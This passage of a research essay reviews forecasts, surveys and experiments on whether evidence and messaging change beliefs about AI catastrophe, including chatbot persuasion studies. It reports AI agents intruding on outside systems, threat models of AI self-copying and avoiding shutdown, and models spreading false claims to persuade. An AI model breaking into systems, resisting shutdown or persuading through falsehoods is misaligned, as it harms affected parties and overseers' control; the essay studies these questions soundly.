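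The climate questions also worked against people who expect technology to advance quickly. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Someone optimistic about every technology could have lost as much accuracy on carbon capture as they gained on AI. The lack of a correlation may therefore mean that short-run skill doesn't carry over to long-run questions, or just that a mixed set of 38 questions can't show whether it does.

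A second problem, which better scoring wouldn't fix, is that all four AI results are about how fast AI improves, not whether it is dangerous. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% if progress is slow and 0.2% if it is fast, while a worried person puts it at 10% and 30%. Both start by giving fast progress a 20% chance, and the results persuade both to raise this to 80%.

| | Overall risk before | Overall risk after |
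|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.12% | 0.18% |
| Worried person | 14% | 26% |

The sceptic has fully accepted that AI is progressing quickly, yet the gap has grown from about 14 percentage points to about 26. Many of the 2023 sceptics were in roughly this position, since they already expected AI to surpass people at most economically relevant work by 2100. Faster progress gave them reason to expect this sooner, but it wasn't evidence that such an AI would want to kill anyone or be able to.

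The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people in all areas, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. This question, too, is about capability. Track records would be more relevant to the dispute if they scored forecasts of intermediate harms, such as how often AI agents cause serious damage without being told to.

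### What forecasters have changed their minds about

LEAP has asked many of the same people the same question twice, so it can detect changes of mind that separate surveys would miss. The question uses Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Participants gave a probability for each level that AI might reach by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the average expected levels in summer 2025 and in April and May 2026.

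| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved most, which halved the difference between them and the experts. Superforecasters most often chose level 7 as the likeliest in 2025 and level 8 nine months later. The difference between the experts and the public grew slightly. But among the experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point. A point is a big step on this scale, so some of that 74% may still have changed their minds noticeably.

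On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than the experts do, whereas in the 2022 tournament they expected slower progress. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. For an AI that succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, the median dates are 2028 for superforecasters and 2030 for experts. The comparison with 2022 isn't exact, because the tournament's AI experts included many people who study AI risk, while LEAP recruits prominent scientists, economists and policy specialists, who aren't necessarily worried about it.

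The dates for AGI may also reflect habit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes evidence, from a limited set of past predictions, that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The dates LEAP collected in 2026 were 21 and 24 years away.

None of these answers measures danger. Agriculture and electricity rank high on the scale because they transformed society, mostly for the better. The superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact the most, and they were also the most optimistic about it. In the same 2026 survey, 69.8% of them expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public.

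LEAP's participants do link faster progress to some harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predicted that losses from cybercrime by 2031 would be about 52% higher if AI progressed rapidly than if it progressed slowly. The median expert also gave about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if progress was rapid. If these experts came to think rapid progress was more likely, they should therefore worry more about cybercrime and authoritarianism, but we can't tell from their answers how much their estimates of extinction risk would change.

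### Whether AI researchers have become more worried

Surveys of AI researchers also suggest that expectations of progress can change without views about safety changing much. In 2022 the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, the date was 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. But AI Impacts, which ran the surveys, found that the priority researchers wanted for work on reducing AI's risks stayed almost the same. In 2023, 70% wanted it to have more priority, much as in 2022, and in both years about a third wanted "much more". The share wanting "much more" had more than doubled since 2016, so the larger shift in attitudes came before ChatGPT.

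Even the 13-year change in the date is less reliable than it looks. In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines being able to do every task was 2047, but the median for every occupation was 2116. Because the answers to two such similar questions differ by 69 years, the respondents probably don't have settled forecasts.

The 2023 survey is still the most useful baseline for researchers' views of the danger itself. Kestin and Soares report that 1,321 researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, over half did, which is at most a small rise.

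Since then, researchers have apparently become keener to slow down. In a survey from summer 2024, four in ten researchers said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should (Tech Brew, 2025). In a newer survey, more than half wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026). Slowing or stopping is a stronger demand than not going as fast as possible, so this looks like a real shift, unless the newer survey reached a more worried set of researchers. But the shift is in support for a policy, and a researcher could want a slower pace because of cyberattacks or lost jobs while still putting the chance of extinction at 1%.

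Other surveys use the word "catastrophe" for much smaller disasters. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of the risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. A single severe hurricane can cost that much, so a sceptic about extinction could agree with all of these estimates.

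For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI agents to improve at programming and mathematics until they could develop AI themselves. They disagreed about what would happen next, and university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers.

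Company researchers can see unpublished results, which is a reason to give their view more weight. They also work among people who expect explosive growth and have a financial interest in it. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these explains the difference. Some outside critics were unconvinced by Anthropic's 2026 warning that AI might soon start improving itself, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In a follow-up to the interviews that August, The Attack Surface accepted that the industry has a history of overpromising, but said that self-improvement was "no longer safe to dismiss as promotional hype".

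### Who has changed their mind about the danger?

The best-known converts changed their minds early, without having seen an AI escape human control. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told *The New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, became publicly worried at around the same time and has credited ChatGPT for the change. Both were responding to what AI could do. Hinton, at least, had been calm largely because he thought such AI was far off, and rapid progress directly undermines that reason. Eric Schmidt had also changed his position by 2023, but mainly because of concerns about malicious use.

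Such incidents came later. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all intruded on outside systems by October 2026. OpenAI paused part of its work on advanced models after the breach of Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

This is some of the evidence that the 2023 sceptics said they lacked. It doesn't settle the crux the two sides shared, which was whether evaluators would find that AI could plan to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Breaking into one company doesn't show that an agent can pay for its own computers or survive an attempt to switch it off. Axios reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has raised the possibility of "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money, buy computing power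 and spread across networks, but it doesn't report that this has happened.

The clearest reactions have come from people who already took the danger seriously. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worried about losing control of AI for years, said in September 2026 that there was now a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). If worried people react to events more strongly than doubters do, the belief gap widens.

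In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. One of them, Stephanie Chan, has worked in AI for a decade and described being "surprised again and again at how rapidly the technology advances". She had changed her mind about the speed of progress, and for her that was enough to justify signing. But the statement doesn't record what the signatories thought before, so we can't tell from it how many of them were once sceptics.

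There is less evidence about policymakers. In a survey of national security practitioners, many said they had revised their predictions about AI in the previous few months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that the survey's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, was sure the loss-of-control incidents would have affected the results, but this is a guess because they happened after the survey closed. The incidents didn't persuade the Trump administration to support a slowdown. Hendrix quotes Trump's explanation that "whoever wins AI, wins".

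Several prominent sceptics, including Dan Williams and Kapoor et al., accept that progress is fast but still doubt that superintelligence will soon drastically change the world. Their positions already allow for more impressive proofs and test scores, so such results can't easily refute them.

A list of converts is also a poor guide to how many people have changed their minds. A famous scientist becoming frightened makes the news, but one hearing of the Hugging Face breach and keeping the same view doesn't. People who have become less worried are easy to miss for the same reason. Among LEAP's returning experts and superforecasters, 11% lowered their forecast of AI's impact by more than a point. A better test would be to ask the 11 sceptics from 2023 for their p(doom) again, since their original forecasts and reasons are on record. The organisers could also ask them whether the break-ins are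 the kind of evidence they had in mind and, if not, what was missing.

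## Which messages and formats have moved the wider public?

Most members of the public haven't already weighed the case for AI risk, as superforecasters and AI researchers often have, so a short text or a lecture is more likely to tell them something new. Researchers and campaigners have tested both, along with news headlines, videos and slogans. Many changed people's answers, but only some tests asked how likely a catastrophe is. Others asked which message people preferred, which policy they supported or how they would vote.

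### One written argument

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small polls from 2024, covering about 570 Americans in all. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again.

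In the main poll of 500 people, 20% (about 100) raised their estimate of p(doom), 15% (about 75) lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. If the arguments had done nothing and people had changed their estimates at random, a split between rises and falls at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The poll is therefore weak evidence that a short argument raises p(doom) at all, and the average increase was tiny, at about 1.3 percentage points.

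One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but the text only argued that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Readers found it the third most compelling. It did badly at raising estimates of the risk, but two of the genuine arguments did worse. Perhaps readers judged whether the claim about music was true, not whether it pointed to any danger. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. Asking users of a tool how convincing a page was may therefore reveal very little about what they now believe. The tool's designers would do better to collect estimates before and after users read a page, and to show some users an irrelevant page for comparison.

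Only about 45 people read each argument, too few for a reliable ranking. In this sample, the arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, for example through catastrophic tools or the speed of change. Arguments about AI as a powerful new agent came next. If a larger study found the same order, an explainer for newcomers could sensibly start with the arguments about human processes, because readers can follow them without first accepting that software could have aims of its own.

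The argument from expert opinion, which some campaigners rely on, did worst of all. The text said that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction, but participants had started with a median estimate of 11% and an average of 24%. A commenter guessed that readers had moved towards the experts' number. If so, the argument worked, since people who trusted the experts had good reason to lower their estimates.

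Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares a p(doom) of 10% to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Campaigners may expect a figure like 5% to frighten people, but a reader who hears it could find it intolerable and still lower their own estimate from 20%. The same figure ought to raise the estimate of a sceptic who starts at 0.1%. A tool that shows everyone the experts' median could therefore narrow the belief gap while making the average user less worried, though researchers have tested messages about expert consensus far more thoroughly on climate change than on AI.

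### Counterarguments and answer boxes

In some of the AI Impacts polls, a list of counterarguments followed each argument. Of the 40 people who saw such a list, 21 lowered their estimates of the risk, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. Estimates rose overall when AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, but the evidence for that rise is weaker.

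The polls can't show that the counterarguments were better, though, because they came last and went unanswered. AI Impacts also compared separate rounds of polling rather than randomly assigning people to see counterarguments or not. A commenter suggested following each counterargument with a response, which might cancel the effect or just reverse it again.

A designer who cares about accuracy has to include the counterarguments, even if leaving them out would raise more concern. The designer also needs to know whether readers are weighing the arguments or just siding with whoever spoke last, and can check by randomising the order. If users who read the sceptic last end up far less worried than users who read the sceptic first, their final estimates reflect the order more than the arguments.

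The way people entered their answers also affected their estimates. Participants typed a number, moved a slider or clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their estimates more in both directions, probably because it is hard to land on the same number twice. Button users gave much lower estimates before they had read anything. Two of the buttons were for "under 1%" and "1–5%", and Nathan Young, who worked on the polls, suspects that these made low answers seem more acceptable. A tool that used buttons at the start and a slider at the end could record a large rise in worry that its contents did not cause. Reminding users of their first answer would remove some of the slider's noise, but might also encourage them to stick to that answer.

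Asking people whether they have changed their minds is less reliable still. *Effective AI Outreach*, which argues for campaigning to the public, describes a pilot in which participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 21% much more concerned. In the AI Impacts poll, where people had to give a number twice, only 20% raised it. The materials and participants differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but asking people whether the reading had an effect encourages them to say yes. Field's before-and-after reading test on AI experts found no clear change.

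### An hour in a lecture hall

The Harvard event in March 2026 gave the case for AI risk much more time. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Attendees chose one of seven ranges for their estimates, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average rose 6 points, from about 51% to 57%.

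| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining attendee had heard nothing. Two people out of ten each moving down one 20-point range would produce the experts' average fall of 4 points, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean the group as a whole changed its mind. Likewise, nine people moving up one range would produce the 12-point rise among those who had heard a little.

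Even so, the Harvard answers moved in one direction much more consistently than those in the AI Impacts poll. About the same share of people changed their estimates, 39% at Harvard and 35% in the poll. But 83% of those who changed at Harvard (29 of 35) raised their estimates, compared with 57% of those who changed in the poll after reading one argument. Random drift can't easily explain why so many of the changes at Harvard were increases.

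There was no control group, so the audience's answers might have moved just as far after an hour on some other subject, or just from answering twice. The survey was anonymous, which reduces the pressure to please the speaker but doesn't remove it. About 180 people had chosen to come and hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and half of them are missing from the results. Forty answered only the first survey, and people who left early or skipped the second may have been the least impressed. The question assumed that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, so the answers aren't forecasts of what will actually happen.

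The pattern by familiarity has its own weakness, because Kestin and Soares asked people only after the event how much they had heard before it. Someone shaken by the talk might underestimate how much they had known, which would make newcomers seem more persuadable than they were.

People also became more confident in their estimates, especially those who had heard only a little, whose confidence rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the link between changed estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but an audience briefly carried away by a good speaker would show the same link. A survey a month later would have helped to tell which had happened.

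Newcomers and experts started from similar estimates, but newcomers gave higher estimates than experts after the event. If the result is real, the event both raised average worry and opened a belief gap between the two groups.

### Headlines about extinction

The strongest evidence that a message can change what the public thinks about AI catastrophe comes from randomised experiments. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three such experiments, run in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Participants read five headlines with opening lines about existential risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject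 but not in tone or quality.

Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe. The increase on a five-point scale was 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point. On the third experiment's ten-point scale, the effect was no longer clear once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

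The effect is real but hard to interpret, because the capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. A reader who decided that AI was more powerful could give a higher answer without thinking a disaster any more likely. Hoes and Gilardi noticed that the question mixed different ideas, and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

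Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. If it does, people who read about extinction should care less about bias or job losses. In the first experiment, these readers instead rated AI as slightly *more* capable of causing present harms. In the second, their ratings of how much present harms would matter fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, which gave the complaint some support, though the result was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction. Hoes and Gilardi asked again in a third experiment with 4,800 people and the drop did not reappear, so readers seem able to worry about both extinction and present harms.

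In that third experiment, people consistently rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. They also rated the two as about equally significant if they happened, which is odd if they were picturing human extinction. Either they had something milder in mind or they couldn't show the difference on a ten-point scale.

The experiments don't address another version of the complaint, which is that influential policy agendas make well-documented harms less visible. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for this argument and notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't settle what happens to funding, expertise or regulators' attention. A newspaper reader can add a worry without dropping another, but a regulator with 20 staff has to choose what they work on.

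### Messages that people say would make them act

Campaigners often care more about getting people to act than about p(doom). In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns seeking action should talk about harms closer to people's daily lives instead of extinction. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

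The survey used *maximum difference scaling*. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times, alongside varying sets of other messages. A message that people pick as best and worst equally often scores about zero. Making people choose between messages avoids a common problem with ratings, where people tend to give everything a high mark.

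Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by the three about children, which did about equally well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. People picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling more often than as the most. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Mental health did poorly mainly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real.

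The test measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages changed anyone's beliefs or led them to act, for example by signing a petition. Because people had to choose between messages, those about extinction could move many people a little and still lose every round to those about jobs. Messages about jobs have a weakness too, since people in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own employment with politics, and tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

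Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why messages about extinction did poorly: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that any of these applies to AI. A simpler explanation is that people think extinction is less likely than job losses, as Hoes and Gilardi's participants did.

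In another poll, the Future of Life Institute had adults rate reasons not to develop advanced AI, and "replacement" and "extinction" did best. The two results are compatible. When asked about superhuman AI, people may consider extinction an excellent reason not to build it, even if mentioning extinction is a poor way to get their attention in everyday life.

Choosing messages by how well they persuade can also favor false claims. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) pools survey experiments on more than 1,000 political videos. Videos that combined AI with economic populism raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. The sample script opens with the claim that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a pro-technology think tank, objects that this figure has no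 credible basis and that mainstream estimates don't come close to it. Blue Rose Research measured how much the videos changed people's votes, so a false claim would score as well as an equally persuasive true one. An information tool designed around what its users respond to would have the same flaw.

### Backing safeguards without expecting disaster

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about jobs and children will lead to rules that also protect against catastrophe, such as safety testing before release and independent audits. This plan doesn't require anyone to change their mind about extinction, and some evidence suggests that people don't need to.

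Engagious ran its first round of focus groups in July 2026 as *dial tests*, in which participants register their reactions continuously while they listen to a script. Both conservatives and liberals supported six policies, including a "kill switch" and government testing for risks, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. That round's script didn't make catastrophe plausible to conservatives, but the story of the Hugging Face breach did in August. Most of the August participants were hearing of the breach for the first time, and many were horrified.

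Engagious recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moving on to the breach, and only then raising catastrophe. This is practitioners' judgement, not an experimental result. The summary doesn't give the number of participants, and everyone who heard the breach story heard about current problems first, so that opening may have contributed nothing. Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants dismissed many of its promises about health and economic growth. Finding out which side has the better case would require a version written by the optimists themselves.

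Polls point the same way on policy, though the size of the majority depends on the wording. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that support for federal oversight among 1,007 likely voters ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking. Support for banning local data centres was 57% when the alternative was data centres without safety rules, but 38% when the alternative included such rules. In the same poll, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Days earlier, The Argument had found that 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely. Even if the wording inflated support for the switch, a large share of the public must want one without thinking extinction likely.

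The AI Policy Institute's questions also show how easily a pollster can confuse support for government action with belief that the risk is serious. One statement combined two claims, that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it, and 84% agreed. A respondent who thought the risk small but saw no harm in Congress looking into it had no answer that matched their view.

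So far, the messages that mobilise people seem to differ from those that change their estimate of catastrophe. Neither Trippenbach and colleagues nor Blue Rose Research asked people how likely a catastrophe was after showing them messages about jobs, so their results don't show whether concern about work increases concern about extinction. The August focus groups are the best hint that one script can do both, but the change in belief was attributed to the account of a real breach, not to the material about jobs. A randomised trial could test this cheaply by giving people the jobs material, the account of the breach, both or neither. It would then ask for their p(doom), the policies they support and where AI ranks among their concerns, and ask again a few weeks later.

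The jobs message may be enough to move voters who already think extinction likely but give AI a low priority, but it gives sceptics no reason to think catastrophe more likely. It could also build support for the wrong rules. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that campaigns about everyday harms could end with age limits for chatbots, which would satisfy the parents who had demanded action but do nothing about a system that resists being switched off.

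## Can a chatbot that answers personal objections change minds?

Anyone writing a fixed text has to guess why each reader disagrees. Two people who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% may have different reasons. One thinks people could always switch a dangerous system off, and the other thinks AI progress is about to stall. A page about the off switch wouldn't address the second person's reason. A chatbot can ask people for their reasons and respond to them. Researchers have tested this idea repeatedly since 2024, though on conspiracy theories and political issues, not AI risk.

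### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Many psychologists thought that arguing with conspiracy theorists was hopeless because the beliefs satisfy a need for control or certainty. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that earlier rebuttals had failed because they were too general. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and each relies on different evidence, so a general rebuttal leaves much of that evidence unanswered.

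Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their evidence, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo received these answers and instructions to talk the participant out of the belief. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. After three exchanges over about eight minutes, they rated their belief again. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated.

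In the first experiment, belief fell by about 21%, compared with 1% in the control group, and the drop was just as large two months later. Only 27% of participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, so nearly three-quarters were still undecided or inclined to believe their theory. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false, so these participants' beliefs probably became more accurate.

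In June 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the paper, warned readers about its data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September, covering 2,044 people instead of 2,190, which still show the drop of roughly 20% and its persistence at two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

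Other studies found similar effects. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues tested chatbots on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election, and report in *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026) that confidence in those claims fell. Tailoring the arguments to a person's values worked no better than tailoring them to the person's information. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with 955 people in which the effect didn't depend on whether participants knew they were talking to a machine, so the evidence itself seems to change minds, regardless of who presents it.

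### How much the conversation adds

None of this shows that a fixed text would have failed. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found that chatbots did about as well as static text or people paid to persuade. A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found a clear advantage for conversation. In it, 19 AI models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. A conversation moved people 41% to 52% further than a 200-word message written by the same model, so the message had about two-thirds of the effect and took much less effort.

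The conversations also lasted nine minutes on average, so they may have been more persuasive because they contained more material, not because they answered the person's own objection. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models extra information about a user, such as their starting opinion and the reasons for it, persuasion rose by only 0.43 percentage points, compared with an average effect of about nine. But even a model without that information could respond to whatever the user typed, so this doesn't quite test the value of answering objections. To isolate that value, researchers would need to compare two conversations with equal amounts of evidence, only one of which responded to what the person had said.

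Training and instructions affected persuasiveness far more than personal details did. Extra training raised it by as much as 51%, and the best instructions, which told the model to provide facts and evidence, raised it by 27%. Telling the model to use *deep canvassing*, which means drawing out a person's experiences and listening without judging, worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a shift of about 0.3 points.

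The same mechanism explains most of AI's advantage over people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by about 14. The debaters who returned for coaching, which included practice against the AI, reached 9.7. They drew level only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as they did, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

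These effects faded, unlike those in the conspiracy study. Between five and ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. Conspiracy theories may be different because people can't easily forget learning that a key piece of evidence is false, whereas friends and news push opinions on housing or tax back toward where they started. A p(doom) depends on both facts and general outlook, so a chatbot's effect on it could last or fade, and anyone testing this should ask people again months later.

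### Persuasive and wrong

The instructions that made models most persuasive also made them less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the average. The errors were probably a side effect of making many claims, since telling a model to invent evidence didn't make it more persuasive.

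Users can't be relied on to notice false claims. In the contest with debaters, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship to whether people felt their partner had made things up. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims works out to about one every 23 seconds, far too fast to check.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested directly whether the truth has an advantage in persuasion. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. Fact-checking software rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

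| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing for | Change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the AI misled people about as effectively as it informed them. The instruction greatly reduced its ability to mislead while leaving most of its ability to correct false beliefs. The AI could still mislead people by arranging true facts to suggest a false conclusion. Companies' choices also affected the results. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote the theories, it usually argued against them, and belief in them fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly promoted them as told, and between 41% and 89% of their claims were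 false. In all the experiments, a follow-up conversation that corrected the false claims undid the effect of the misleading one.

Telling a chatbot to be accurate would help less with AI risk, because the main claims are about the future and nobody can check them yet. Without writing a false sentence, the chatbot could mention that AI agents have broken into outside companies but leave out superforecasters' low estimates of the risk, or do the reverse. Its designers can measure this problem by randomly telling it to argue for a high or a low estimate. If it moves users equally far in both directions, its persuasiveness is not evidence for either estimate.

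### The user has to start the conversation

Nearly all these experiments recruited people for a persuasive conversation they might never have started themselves. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 people to use an assistant they had built. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

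The covert campaign moved support for paying everyone $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, though a broader index did show a small effect. The open conversation moved support by 21 points. The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes. Even so, covert argument had clear weaknesses, as four in ten users never saw a basic income mentioned, and those whose habits gave the assistant more openings to argue for it weren't persuaded any more than the rest. Users also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

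Attracting users to a tool about AI risk may be harder than persuading them. Voters who give AI a low priority have little reason to open a chatbot about it, and people who do open one are probably already interested. A trial that pays a random sample to talk to the chatbot could therefore find a large effect that the public launch does not reproduce.

### What a warning does

A chatbot may be less persuasive if it explains its purpose. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their views. Some first read a few sentences warning that AI models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may present information selectively. The warning cut the shift in opinion by about 48%, though that figure depends on how the results are combined. The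 average shift without the warning was around 8 points, with a wide margin of error, and the warning reduced it by about 2 points. The warning didn't detectably reduce general trust in AI.

Some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take, and this made no significant difference. Once people know that a tool might be one-sided, telling them which side it takes may therefore do little to reduce its effect. Labelling a message as AI-written doesn't seem to weaken it either, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, so apparently the intent to persuade is what puts people on guard.

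The warning makes the tool less persuasive, which is a real loss if people start resisting everything, including good evidence. But if they check claims and reject only the bad ones, they become more accurate. Orchinik and Rand can't tell which happened, because they studied political opinions with reasonable arguments on both sides and didn't test factual beliefs. Giving the same warning before accurate and inaccurate conversations would show which effect it has.

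Until someone does that, disclosure seems worth the downsides. A sceptic who discovers that a "neutral" guide was built to alarm them has good reason to discount everything it told them. Giving users a way to check claims may help more than a warning does. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a Penn State study in which a more conversational style made people trust a chatbot more, even when it was badly wrong. Tools for checking the chatbot's answers made them more sceptical.

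### Chatbots about AI risk

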